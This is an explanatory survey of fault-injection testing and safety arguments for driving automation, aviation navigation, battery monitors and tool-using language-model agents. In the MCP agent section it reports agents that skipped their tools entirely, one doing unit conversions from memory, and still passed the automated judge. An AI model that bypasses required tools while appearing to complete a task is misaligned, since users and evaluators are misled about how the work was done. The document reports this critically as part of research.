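The effect of a wrong distance depends mostly on whether the emergency brake receives the same wrong distance. The brake divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to a collision. It starts to act when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 6 m behind a vehicle at 13.4 m/s. The time to a collision is 6 / 1.6 = 3.75 seconds and the threshold is 15 / 3.8 = 3.95 seconds, so the car brakes. If the fault adds 38 m to the distance, the calculated time is 44 / 1.6 = 27.5 seconds and the car does not brake.

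Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents due to wrong curvature, although it cannot steer. In these runs, the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, and the brake stopped it before it left the lane. This protection depended on traffic, because the brake would have had nothing to react to on an empty road.

The simulated driver prevented 48.3% of the accidents due to wrong curvature when reacting in 2.5 seconds, and 77.5% when reacting in one second. Small differences in these results could be due to chance, because with 120 runs the margin of error can reach about nine percentage points.

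For the combined fault, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with both automatic safeguards prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the order of priority, since emergency braking overrides a driver who could have steered to safety. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because the driver and the command check prevented only 38% without emergency braking, and adding it raised this to 52%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the command check. They did not test the driver and emergency braking without the check, which would help to separate the two effects.

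Safeguards are easier to compare if they all face exactly the same wrong decisions. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) achieved this by recording a driving network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The car then behaves as if the network had missed the obstacle, and any difference in the outcome comes from the safeguard.

The simulations compared three designs. The first is the network alone. The second, Perception Simplex, adds a simple lidar program that provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. If the network misses an obstacle, the program brakes the car to a stop, which prevents a collision as long as the car stays below a calculated speed. The program does not know where the lanes are, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. The third design, Synergistic Simplex,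 lets the program use the network's lane estimates. It then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

Each design had ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with one in the next lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
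| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected car completed the route, because a run ended once the car had stopped. In a separate test with different planning software, the safety program gave the planner the obstacle's position, and the car drove around it and completed 29 of 39 routes.

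Once the safety program has slowed the car, a network running live would receive different images and might give different commands. The replayed commands stay the same, so these runs do not show whether the network would then detect the obstacle or counteract the safety program.

Bansal and colleagues also assume that the lane estimates are correct, and they calculate what happens if the lanes and the obstacle are both wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety program. The probability of failure is then

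- f₁ for Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) for Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) for the network alone.

For example, with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk to reduce unnecessary stops, and point out that Perception Simplex does not guarantee safety in this case either. How much the risk matters depends on how often both errors occur together. In their test, a single network detects both lanes and obstacles, so one flipped bit in a layer that serves both tasks could cause both errors. They did not inject such a fault.

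### Language-model agents with faulty tools

A car's controller has repeated chances to correct an error because its camera delivers a new image many times a second, but a language-model agent that receives a wrong response from a tool may never get a better one. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents cope with faulty responses. Their agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. A program between the agent and its tools can delay, drop or change a response, or replace it with an error message.

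Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults on 13,824 failures that users and developers had reported in public software projects. Of these, 91% were permanent and 71% produced an explicit error message. People are more likely to report persistent faults, so the researchers describe the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in normal use.

The experiment used two versions of the open model gpt-oss, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each ran in three frameworks, the software that passes requests and responses between model and tools. In each framework, each model ran 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the injection program, with the program passing on every response unchanged, and with the program injecting faults. The second condition tested whether the program does harm by itself, and the results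 showed no sign that it does.

Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a fall of 60%. Yet agents still finished about 93% of the faulty runs without a timeout or a crash, so checking only whether runs finished would have missed most of the damage.

In 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, no fault occurred. Excluding these runs, the score fell by 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent made no tool calls but gave an answer that the automated judge accepted. One agent that was supposed to use a unit converter did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Such an agent is unaffected by tool faults only because it doesn't use the tools, which would be dangerous in a task that needs current data.

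Iannillo and colleagues found no evidence that the larger model coped better with faults. They divided each score with faults by the corresponding score without them. The two models' ratios differed by only 0.009, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37. Agents kept about 40% of their score on average, so a difference near either end of that interval would be large. The data therefore do not rule out a large advantage for either model, and the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than they support.

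The two models also faced different numbers of faults, an average of 4.6 per run for the larger and 3.9 for the smaller. The frameworks differed more, from 1.8 faults per run with OpenAI's to 8.6 with the one from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the method for generating the tasks. Agents in these two frameworks lost somewhat more of their score than agents in the third, LangChain, which received 2.3 faults per run. The number of faults cannot fully explain this, because OpenAI's framework received fewer than LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues suspect that the way a framework handles errors matters more than the size of the model, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

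Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides little evidence about temporary faults, the kind for which Mazumder and Lia's automatic retries helped.

### What each study held fixed

The conditions that stay the same in every run limit how far a result carries:

| Study | Held fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nascimento and colleagues | One intersection and one simple controller | Other traffic, and controllers that reject implausible positions |
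| Hegde and colleagues | One network, one bit per weight, and 12 km/h in the main test | Other bits, and most faults at higher speeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Size and timing of the errors, and the driver's rules | Accidental faults, and how real drivers react |
| Bansal and colleagues | The network's commands, stationary obstacles and correct lane estimates | The network's response to an intervention, and lane errors |
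| Iannillo and colleagues | Tasks and the mix of faults, but not the number per run | The effect of model size when both models face equally many faults |

Because of these differences, failure rates from separate studies are not comparable. Chen and colleagues' faults caused an accident in every unprotected run, while Hegde and colleagues' faults caused one in fewer than 1%. OpenPilot, the system Chen and colleagues tested, is not necessarily more fragile. It was travelling at about 80 km/h, and its errors were chosen to imitate successful attacks. The lane-keeping car in the other study moved at little more than jogging speed, and the flipped bits often disturbed only some of its estimates.

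A comparison within a study is more likely to apply elsewhere when only one thing changes and the reason for the difference is clear. An emergency brake given a wrong distance will brake too late on any road, so the advantage of a separate sensor should hold well beyond Chen and colleagues' six traffic situations, though the exact figures of 19% and 100% probably will not. Nascimento and colleagues found that errors to the right are worse than errors to the left, but this may reverse at an intersection where the traffic comes from the other side.

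Only Bansal and colleagues' experiments include a component with a proved safety property, and that component is the lidar program rather than the neural network. Their proof assumes that every sensor works, and they injected no sensor faults, so the experiments do not test what happens when a sensor fails.

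## From passed simulations to a claim about the system

A simulated car may complete every fault scenario on a list without a collision. To conclude that a real car is safe when parts fail, engineers must also assume things the simulations cannot establish, such as that the list is complete and the simulator is accurate. In a safety argument, they state these assumptions and give evidence for each.

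### Why one worst case is rarely enough

Engineers usually don't know which fault scenario is worst, and the largest fault is often a poor guess. If they did know, they could skip nearly all the runs, because a car that passed the worst scenario would pass the others too.

Suppose the braking car estimates distance exactly and has a radar that serves only as a check. If the camera estimate and the radar reading differ by more than 8 m, the car brakes at once. A fault that starts 60 m from the obstacle adds a constant error to the camera estimate:

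| Added error | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Brakes at 27 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 7 m | Brakes at 23 m | Hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s |
| 20 m | Detects the mismatch and brakes at 60 m | Stops 35 m short |

Only errors between 5 m and 8 m cause a collision, so a campaign that tested only the 20 m error would produce no collisions. For the same reason, *AMISS* (2026), a study of aircraft navigation by magnetic maps, injects map errors of 25 nanotesla, which are 6.25 times the normal error and only just detectable.

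A larger disturbance to a network's input does not always change its output more. Skoglund and colleagues held single bits of a battery's voltage, current and temperature readings at 0 and recorded how much this changed a network's estimate of the battery's charge. Faults in the temperature readings changed the estimate the least, even though those readings changed the most.

Engineers also need the whole list because they change the design when a run fails, and a change that helps in one scenario can cause harm in another. If they reran only the repaired scenario, they would not notice the harm. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that reaches a patient in time from everywhere except the kitchen. Adjusting its network's weights to fix the kitchen may make it late from the living room.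 Their repair method protects the starting positions for which a verifier has already proved success, and runs the verifier again afterwards. It repaired 81.4% of the failed starting regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for a simulated hill-climbing car.

Simulating only the worst case is enough when the scenarios can be clearly ordered by severity. Weaker brakes lengthen the stopping distance, so if the car stops in time when it brakes at 7 m/s², it also stops in time at 7.5 m/s² under the same conditions. This holds unless a safeguard reacts only to the weaker brakes.

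Sometimes engineers can calculate the worst case. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) study an aircraft whose neural network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. A program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these corners, and rejects the image if the corners do not fit together. A wrong corner therefore shifts the calculated position, but also creates a mismatch that may reveal the fault. The most dangerous fault causes a large shift relative to the mismatch it creates, and is as large as it can be while still having a real chance of going undetected.

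Their bound on the position error is

PL = g × λ + k × σ

Here g is the largest shift per unit of mismatch that any fault in the hypothesis can cause, and λ is the largest mismatch that the test could miss with a chosen small probability. The term k × σ allows for ordinary noise. If g is 2 m, λ is 8 and the noise term is 5 m, the bound is 21 m. This single calculation covers wrong corners of every size and direction because the method treats the position as a linear function of the corners. The bound is an approximation because the real geometry is curved, and a car that switches between braking and not braking is much further from linear.

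### The argument in five premises

Without a reliable worst case, the argument for the system has to go through the whole list:

1. The list contains every fault that matters.
2. Engineers ran each scenario under enough operating conditions.
3. The simulator behaves like the real system.
4. The outcome check captures safety.
5. The deployed system is the one that engineers simulated.

The conclusion that the system is safe when parts fail depends on two assumptions: the passed runs were valid, and the faults in them actually took effect. If either assumption is false, the system may still be safe, but the runs no longer show it.

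### Faults outside the list

Real parts fail in ways that no designer would list. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* describes how four Space Shuttle control computers stopped agreeing in 2008, although all four were working. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them messages. The crack turned the diode into a capacitor, so each message started weakly and grew stronger, and only some of the computers could read its first bits.

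In another case, a customer assumed that a faulty connection between two electronic boxes could only stick at a constant value, and relied on transformers to block constant signals. During a laboratory test, an input stuck and repeatedly triggered a protection circuit, which turned the constant value into a 174 kHz signal that could have disabled the second box. Simulating a constant signal on the connection would not have revealed this problem.

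Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours with real systems in operation. By the 3/n rule, a designer who has never seen a particular fault in 5,000 hours can claim only that it occurs less than about 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Safety-critical systems often have to meet limits between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The computer scientist David Powell introduced a measure for this problem, assumption coverage, in 1992. *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, by Freiling and Armknecht, defines it as the probability that a failed component behaves as assumed. If engineers assume that a failed camera always freezes, and 99 of 100 failed cameras do, the coverage is 99%.

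Suppose faults occur in a system at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and 1% of them are not on the list. Unlisted faults then occur at 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many simulations pass. Engineers have to assume that any unlisted fault might cause an accident, so they add this rate to the bound for listed faults. That bound is about 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour after 300 randomly drawn runs without a failure and 10⁻¹⁰ after three million. The bound on the total accident rate therefore falls only from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

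*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, quotes a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for civil aircraft. To meet that limit, the list in this example would have to cover 99.999% of faults. Most unlisted faults may well be harmless, but the simulations provide no evidence of that.

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, writes the general relation as

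P(safe) = P(safe | X) × P(X) + ε

X is the set of assumptions, and ε is the probability that the assumptions fail but the system stays safe anyway. Since engineers have no evidence for ε, P(X) limits the safety they can claim.

One remedy is to assume less about how parts fail. A computer that may send anything at all when it fails includes one that falls silent, so a design that tolerates the first also tolerates the second. This raises the coverage, but such designs need more hardware. Tolerating one silent computer takes two computers, whereas tolerating one that may do anything takes four. More computers also means more failures. With Powell's figures of one failure per computer every five years and a mission of ten hours, the probability that the system fails comes out roughly as follows:

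| Share of failed computers that fall silent | Two computers | Four computers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.9% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.99% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The larger system is better only if failed components cannot be relied on to go silent. The remedy does not work for a car that depends on one camera, because no controller can handle an arbitrary fault in its only sensor.

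Engineers can also reserve part of the permitted risk for faults they do not examine, and the method of Beyer Bruvik and colleagues includes a term for this. With four runway corners, the method can check only one wrong corner at a time, so the reserved part must cover cases where two or more are wrong. If each corner is wrong in one image in a thousand, independently of the others, this happens in about six images in a million, which already exceeds a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, because nobody has calibrated statistics on how often such networks misplace a corner. The fault rate is often the least well-supported number in the safety argument for a neural network, whereas satellite navigation has decades of monitoring data to draw on.

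### Several faults with one cause

A complete list of single faults may also fail to show how they occur together. Suppose a car's camera and radar each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. If 1% of the camera's failures come from a power supply that also feeds the radar, the probability is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, and the shared supply causes nearly all double failures.

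Software makes the problem worse, because identical programs given the same inputs fail in the same way. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in which the same numerical overflow shut down the backup navigation unit and, just afterwards, the main one. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its automatic brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, and the crew stopped it about 9 m before the end of the runway. The software had been in service for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a bound of only about one failure in three million flights.

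The standard defence is diversity, such as different sensors, different processors or programs from separate teams. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that diversity helps but has no accepted measure. Separate teams that work from the same wrong requirement will all write faulty programs, and in one experiment, 27 independently written programs shared more faults than expected by chance. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also share faults.

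Physically separated parts can also fail from a shared cause. Driscoll reports that a capacitor exploded in one of three redundant trays of a military system, and fragments of its casing disabled the other two. Engineers can inject a shared cause they have thought of by making several parts fail together, but they cannot conclude from single-fault runs that no shared cause exists.

### Enough operating conditions

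Conditions other than the road or the weather can determine whether a fault is harmless or serious. In the battery experiment, holding the eleventh bit of the voltage reading at 1 made no difference to the network's estimate until the charge fell below about 44%, and then changed it significantly.

The reason is the number format. The software scales each reading to a value between 0 and 1 and stores it in 64 bits. For values from 0.5 up to 1, the eleventh bit is already 1, so a reading of 0.8 stays 0.8. For values from 0.25 up to 0.5, the bit should be 0, and forcing it to 1 multiplies the value by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. The voltage reading falls as the battery empties, so a test that used only a well-charged battery would have passed without the fault taking effect.

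Some conditions are much harder to anticipate. Driscoll describes a military processor that lost one subroutine from memory, but only when someone reset it at certain temperatures in a test chamber. The temperature changed the order in which two chips started, which switched off the signal that preserved the memory's contents. Blowing air of the same temperature over the parts did not reproduce the failure.

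Engineers can vary conditions at random, or choose values on both sides of every point where the system's behaviour changes. Random variation lets them bound the failure rate, but it rarely reveals dangers that need several unusual conditions at once. If a fault is harmful only when three independent conditions coincide, and each holds on one trip in 20, then one trip in 8,000 is dangerous. A campaign of 300 random trips has a 96% chance of including none of these. By choosing values deliberately, engineers can find the danger in a few runs, but only if someone suspects it.

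### The simulator and the real system

A racing-car experiment shows that a correct proof about a model can fail to hold for a real vehicle. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small car through corridors using lidar distance measurements. A verifier proved that ten of the 12 networks that used 21 laser rays each would keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

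They then drove the real car, ten times per network in each of two settings. With most reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, the ten verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, they completed only 64. A laser ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the lidar then registers open space where there is a wall. The model of the lidar did not include this, although more than 90% of the other rays were within 5 cm of its predictions. (Ivanov and colleagues call the missing rays lidar faults. Under the definition used here, a shiny wall is part of the operating condition, because the lidar works as built.)

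They also removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, and the same networks tended to fail:

| Network | Verified | Real runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Real runs without a crash, uncovered | Safe simulated runs with missing rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 24% |
| B | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 51% |
| C | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 75% |
| D | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 83% |
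| E | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Not reported |

In the uncovered corridor, network A crashed every time even though it had been proved safe, while network E, which the verifier could not prove safe, crashed only twice. The simulation with missing rays separated the weak networks from the strong ones, though its failure rates did not match the real ones closely. This simulation was possible only because the real crashes had shown what to simulate.

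Research on this gap has grown since then, but much of it does not test whether a system that passes or fails in simulation would do the same in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator hides a failure that occurs in reality, from false alarms, when it produces a failure that does not. They also cite evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system. Most of the studies try to narrow the gap, for instance with more realistic images or traffic, but more realistic images do not guarantee that a car that crashes in the simulator would crash on the road. Only 61 of the studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes.

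Engineers can subtract the simulator's maximum error from the safety margin if they know it. If the simulated car stops 3 m short of the obstacle and the simulator misplaces the stopping point by at most 2 m, the real car stops at least 1 m short. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound of this kind from data, for every state and command. The bound applies to the average over random noise and holds with a stated probability. Each quantity in the state adds its own chance that the bound fails, so with four quantities and a 1% chance for each, the bound holds with at least 96% probability.

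Faults make validation harder because they push the system into states that normal driving rarely reaches. The model of the racing car assumes that its wheels do not slip sideways, which is reasonable at the low speeds of the experiment. If a fault turned the wheels sharply at high speed, that assumption could fail when an accurate result matters most. Comparing the simulator with fault-free drives cannot show whether it is accurate under such faults. Engineers need some physical tests with faults, such as weakened brakes on a closed track, and have to extrapolate to faults too dangerous to try.

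### What the outcome check measures

Even a precise check can measure the wrong thing. Skoglund and colleagues measured how far the estimated battery charge moved but not in which direction, although the most serious hazard arises when the estimate is too low. If a battery is at 80%, an estimate of 70% may lead a charger to overfill it, which can overheat it, whereas an estimate of 90% only makes the charger stop early. A measure that ignores direction counts both as errors of 10 percentage points.

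The usual remedy is to derive the check from a hazard analysis. Hawkins (2025) does this for a network that detects stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. One requirement is that the network correctly detects stop signs in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of a sign. Another limits false detections, because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The check "no collision with the obstacle" for the braking car would miss that danger.

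Meeting the 95% requirement may not be enough for safety when parts can fail. At 20 m/s and 20 images a second, a car takes 80 images while it covers the last 80 m before a sign. If it fails to detect the sign in four scattered images on every approach, it meets the requirement and the misses are probably harmless. It also meets the requirement if it misses one sign in 20 in all 80 images, but then it drives past that sign without stopping. A persistent fault is likely to cause this kind of failure. Hawkins has the system's designer specify how many detections the car needs for each sign, and a fault campaign could check directly whether the car gets that many.

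Running several checks in parallel reduces the risk of missing a harm, such as the steering wheel swinging violently in the drives where the car stayed in its lane. But the checks cover only the harms that someone has specified.

### Updates and retraining

Engineers often sell a different version of a system from the one they simulated. Driscoll gives an example of how a small change can invalidate very thorough testing. A program had three routines, A, B and C, and engineers had tested A and C with every possible combination of input and internal state. After a trivial change to A, routine B began to misbehave because of C, which nobody had changed.

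C used a library that counted the bits of a word from 1, while C's programmer counted from 0. Whenever C tried to change bit 0, it changed a bit 4,095 words further on in memory. Before the update, that bit was in an unused part of B. The change to A moved B slightly, so the bit became part of one of B's instructions. The tests of C were complete for C alone but did not cover its effects on the rest of memory.

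Retraining a network can change all its weights, so proofs and simulations of the old network do not apply to the new one. Differences in hardware or arithmetic can matter too. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development environment and the one where the system will run, and to evaluate their effect on safety.

The direct solution is to repeat the campaign for every version, with the stored faults and some new ones. Without new faults, engineers may tune the system until it passes the old scenarios without making it safer in general. They can also check a new version against data from the real system before they deploy it. Tangri and Calliess (2026) do this in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, using recordings of the old controller, which they assume to be safe.

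Suppose the old controller brakes early on 90% of trips and late on 10%, and the new one would brake early on 80% and late on 20%. As in importance sampling, recorded trips with early braking get a weight of 0.8 / 0.9, and those with late braking get a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. If early braking has an average penalty of 1 and late braking 5, the old controller's average penalty is 1.4. The weighted recordings give an estimate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 for the new controller before it has driven. The method allows deployment only if an upper confidence bound on the new controller's average penalty is below a set limit.

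A simple version of the method divides the permitted probability of error among all future updates. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares keep shrinking and never add up to more than 5%, so one guarantee covers an unlimited number of updates. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, although a controller trained in such a simulator may need more recordings to pass.

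Many neural controllers do not meet the method's conditions. Both controllers must choose their actions partly at random, and the old one must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take. "Safe" also means only that the average cost stays below the limit. The method does not replace fault injection, because faults are rare and the recordings contain few of them. A camera that freezes once in 1,000 hours has about a 10% chance of freezing in 100 hours of recordings.

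### Three strengths of conclusion

Passed checks can support three different claims, and reports often call all of them "verified" or "safe". For the braking car, they might be:

| Conclusion | Example | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the model | No freeze of up to 0.15 seconds causes a collision at 20 m/s, if the estimates are within 2 m and the brakes deliver 8 m/s² | Other faults, and whether the real car matches the model |
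| Failure rate bounded | After 300 random freezes without a collision, at most 1% of freezes cause one, with 95% confidence | Which freezes are dangerous, and whether real freezes follow the same distribution |
| No failure found | A search program tried 300 freezes and found no collision | How often freezes cause collisions |

A proof removes doubt about untested cases within its model, but it needs the same evidence that the model is right as a simulation does. For a given car, a proof about one kind of freeze may be less informative about overall safety than a bound on the failure rate under a realistic mixture of faults.

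After bounding the rate, engineers still need a model of how often faults occur. Arlat and colleagues combine such a model with their fault-injection results. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) cautions that a risk calculated from a model may differ from the risk in operation. The two agree only if the model correctly represents the errors, fault types, fault rates and dependencies.

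Researchers disagree about how much can be proved about a system that contains a neural network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees such systems need, because large networks are too complex to analyse and their environments are too uncertain. They propose seeking statistical guarantees and connecting those for the network with those for the whole system.

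They also doubt that a neural network for a real application can ever be free of failures, because testers find failures so easily. This matters because successful tests are much more informative when engineers are already confident that a program has no faults at all. *Assurance cases*, an overview by the research institute SRI, describes a result by the safety researchers Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. If engineers are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and it has handled m demands without failing, they can be reasonably confident that it will handle another 10m, with a probability of at least about 93% even under the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10% of doubt. Without the initial confidence, they can barely expect it to handle another m.

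If Bensalem and colleagues are right, engineers cannot claim such confidence for a network that interprets street scenes. They might be able to claim it for a short program that monitors the network, because they can prove the program's code correct. A few years of failure-free operation would then support a stronger claim about the monitor than about the network.

### A safety case for a battery

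A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for every step. It is a natural place to combine proofs with fault simulations. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) observes that the two methods complement each other but that engineers rarely use the results of one when applying the other.

Skoglund and colleagues' battery study shows what such a combination could look like. Their neural network estimates an electric car's battery charge from the last 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. A simpler, non-AI program monitors voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent dangerous overheating. This arrangement, which they call a safety cage, lets them assess the monitor under ISO 26262 with established methods and reserve ISO/PAS 8800 for the network.

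The division must leave no gaps. Hawkins's argument for the stop-sign detector, for example, covers only the network's own insufficiencies, on the assumption that developers deal with hardware faults elsewhere. If those responsible for the hardware assume in turn that the network tolerates a few wrong bits, nobody has examined whether it does. Injecting faults into the network's inputs and weights can provide evidence on this.

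Skoglund and colleagues held each of 62 bits in each of the three inputs at 0 and then at 1, for a total of 372 faults. Some faults changed the battery estimate so much that they consider it essential for the monitor to detect them. They have no proof about the network, and describe AI models as too opaque for formal methods to establish whether the models meet their safety requirements. The ACAS Xu proofs show that this claim is too sweeping for small networks and narrow properties. But a proof would be difficult here, because each battery estimate depends on 900 numbers.

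Suppose engineers nevertheless proved that the estimate is never more than 5 percentage points too low for any correct set of readings in a stated range. Two faults in the voltage reading show how the proof and the simulations would divide the work:

- A stuck exponent bit turns 0.4 into 1.6. The value is outside the range from 0 to 1, so the proof no longer applies, but a simple range check can detect the fault.
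- A stuck fraction bit turns 0.8 into 0.55. This is a perfectly plausible reading, so the range check passes it. The network may respond correctly to 0.55 and still be badly wrong about the battery.

Engineers can get the range to check from the proof, and they can also prove that the checking code works. For the second fault, they need to simulate the battery, charger and monitor together to find out whether the monitor intervenes before the battery overheats. The results may show that the charger needs a larger margin or a second voltage sensor. Engineers can also use any counterexample the verifier finds as a simulation scenario.

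The monitor is the critical part of this safety case, and Skoglund and colleagues have left testing it to future work. They point out that it must intervene for every type of network failure, or the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements. The monitor uses voltage and temperature, two of the network's three inputs. If the monitor and the network read the same faulty voltage sensor, the monitor may fail just when it is needed, like the emergency brake that received the corrupted distance. To test for this, engineers would have to inject the fault at the sensor, before the signal divides, and not only into the network's copy of the data.
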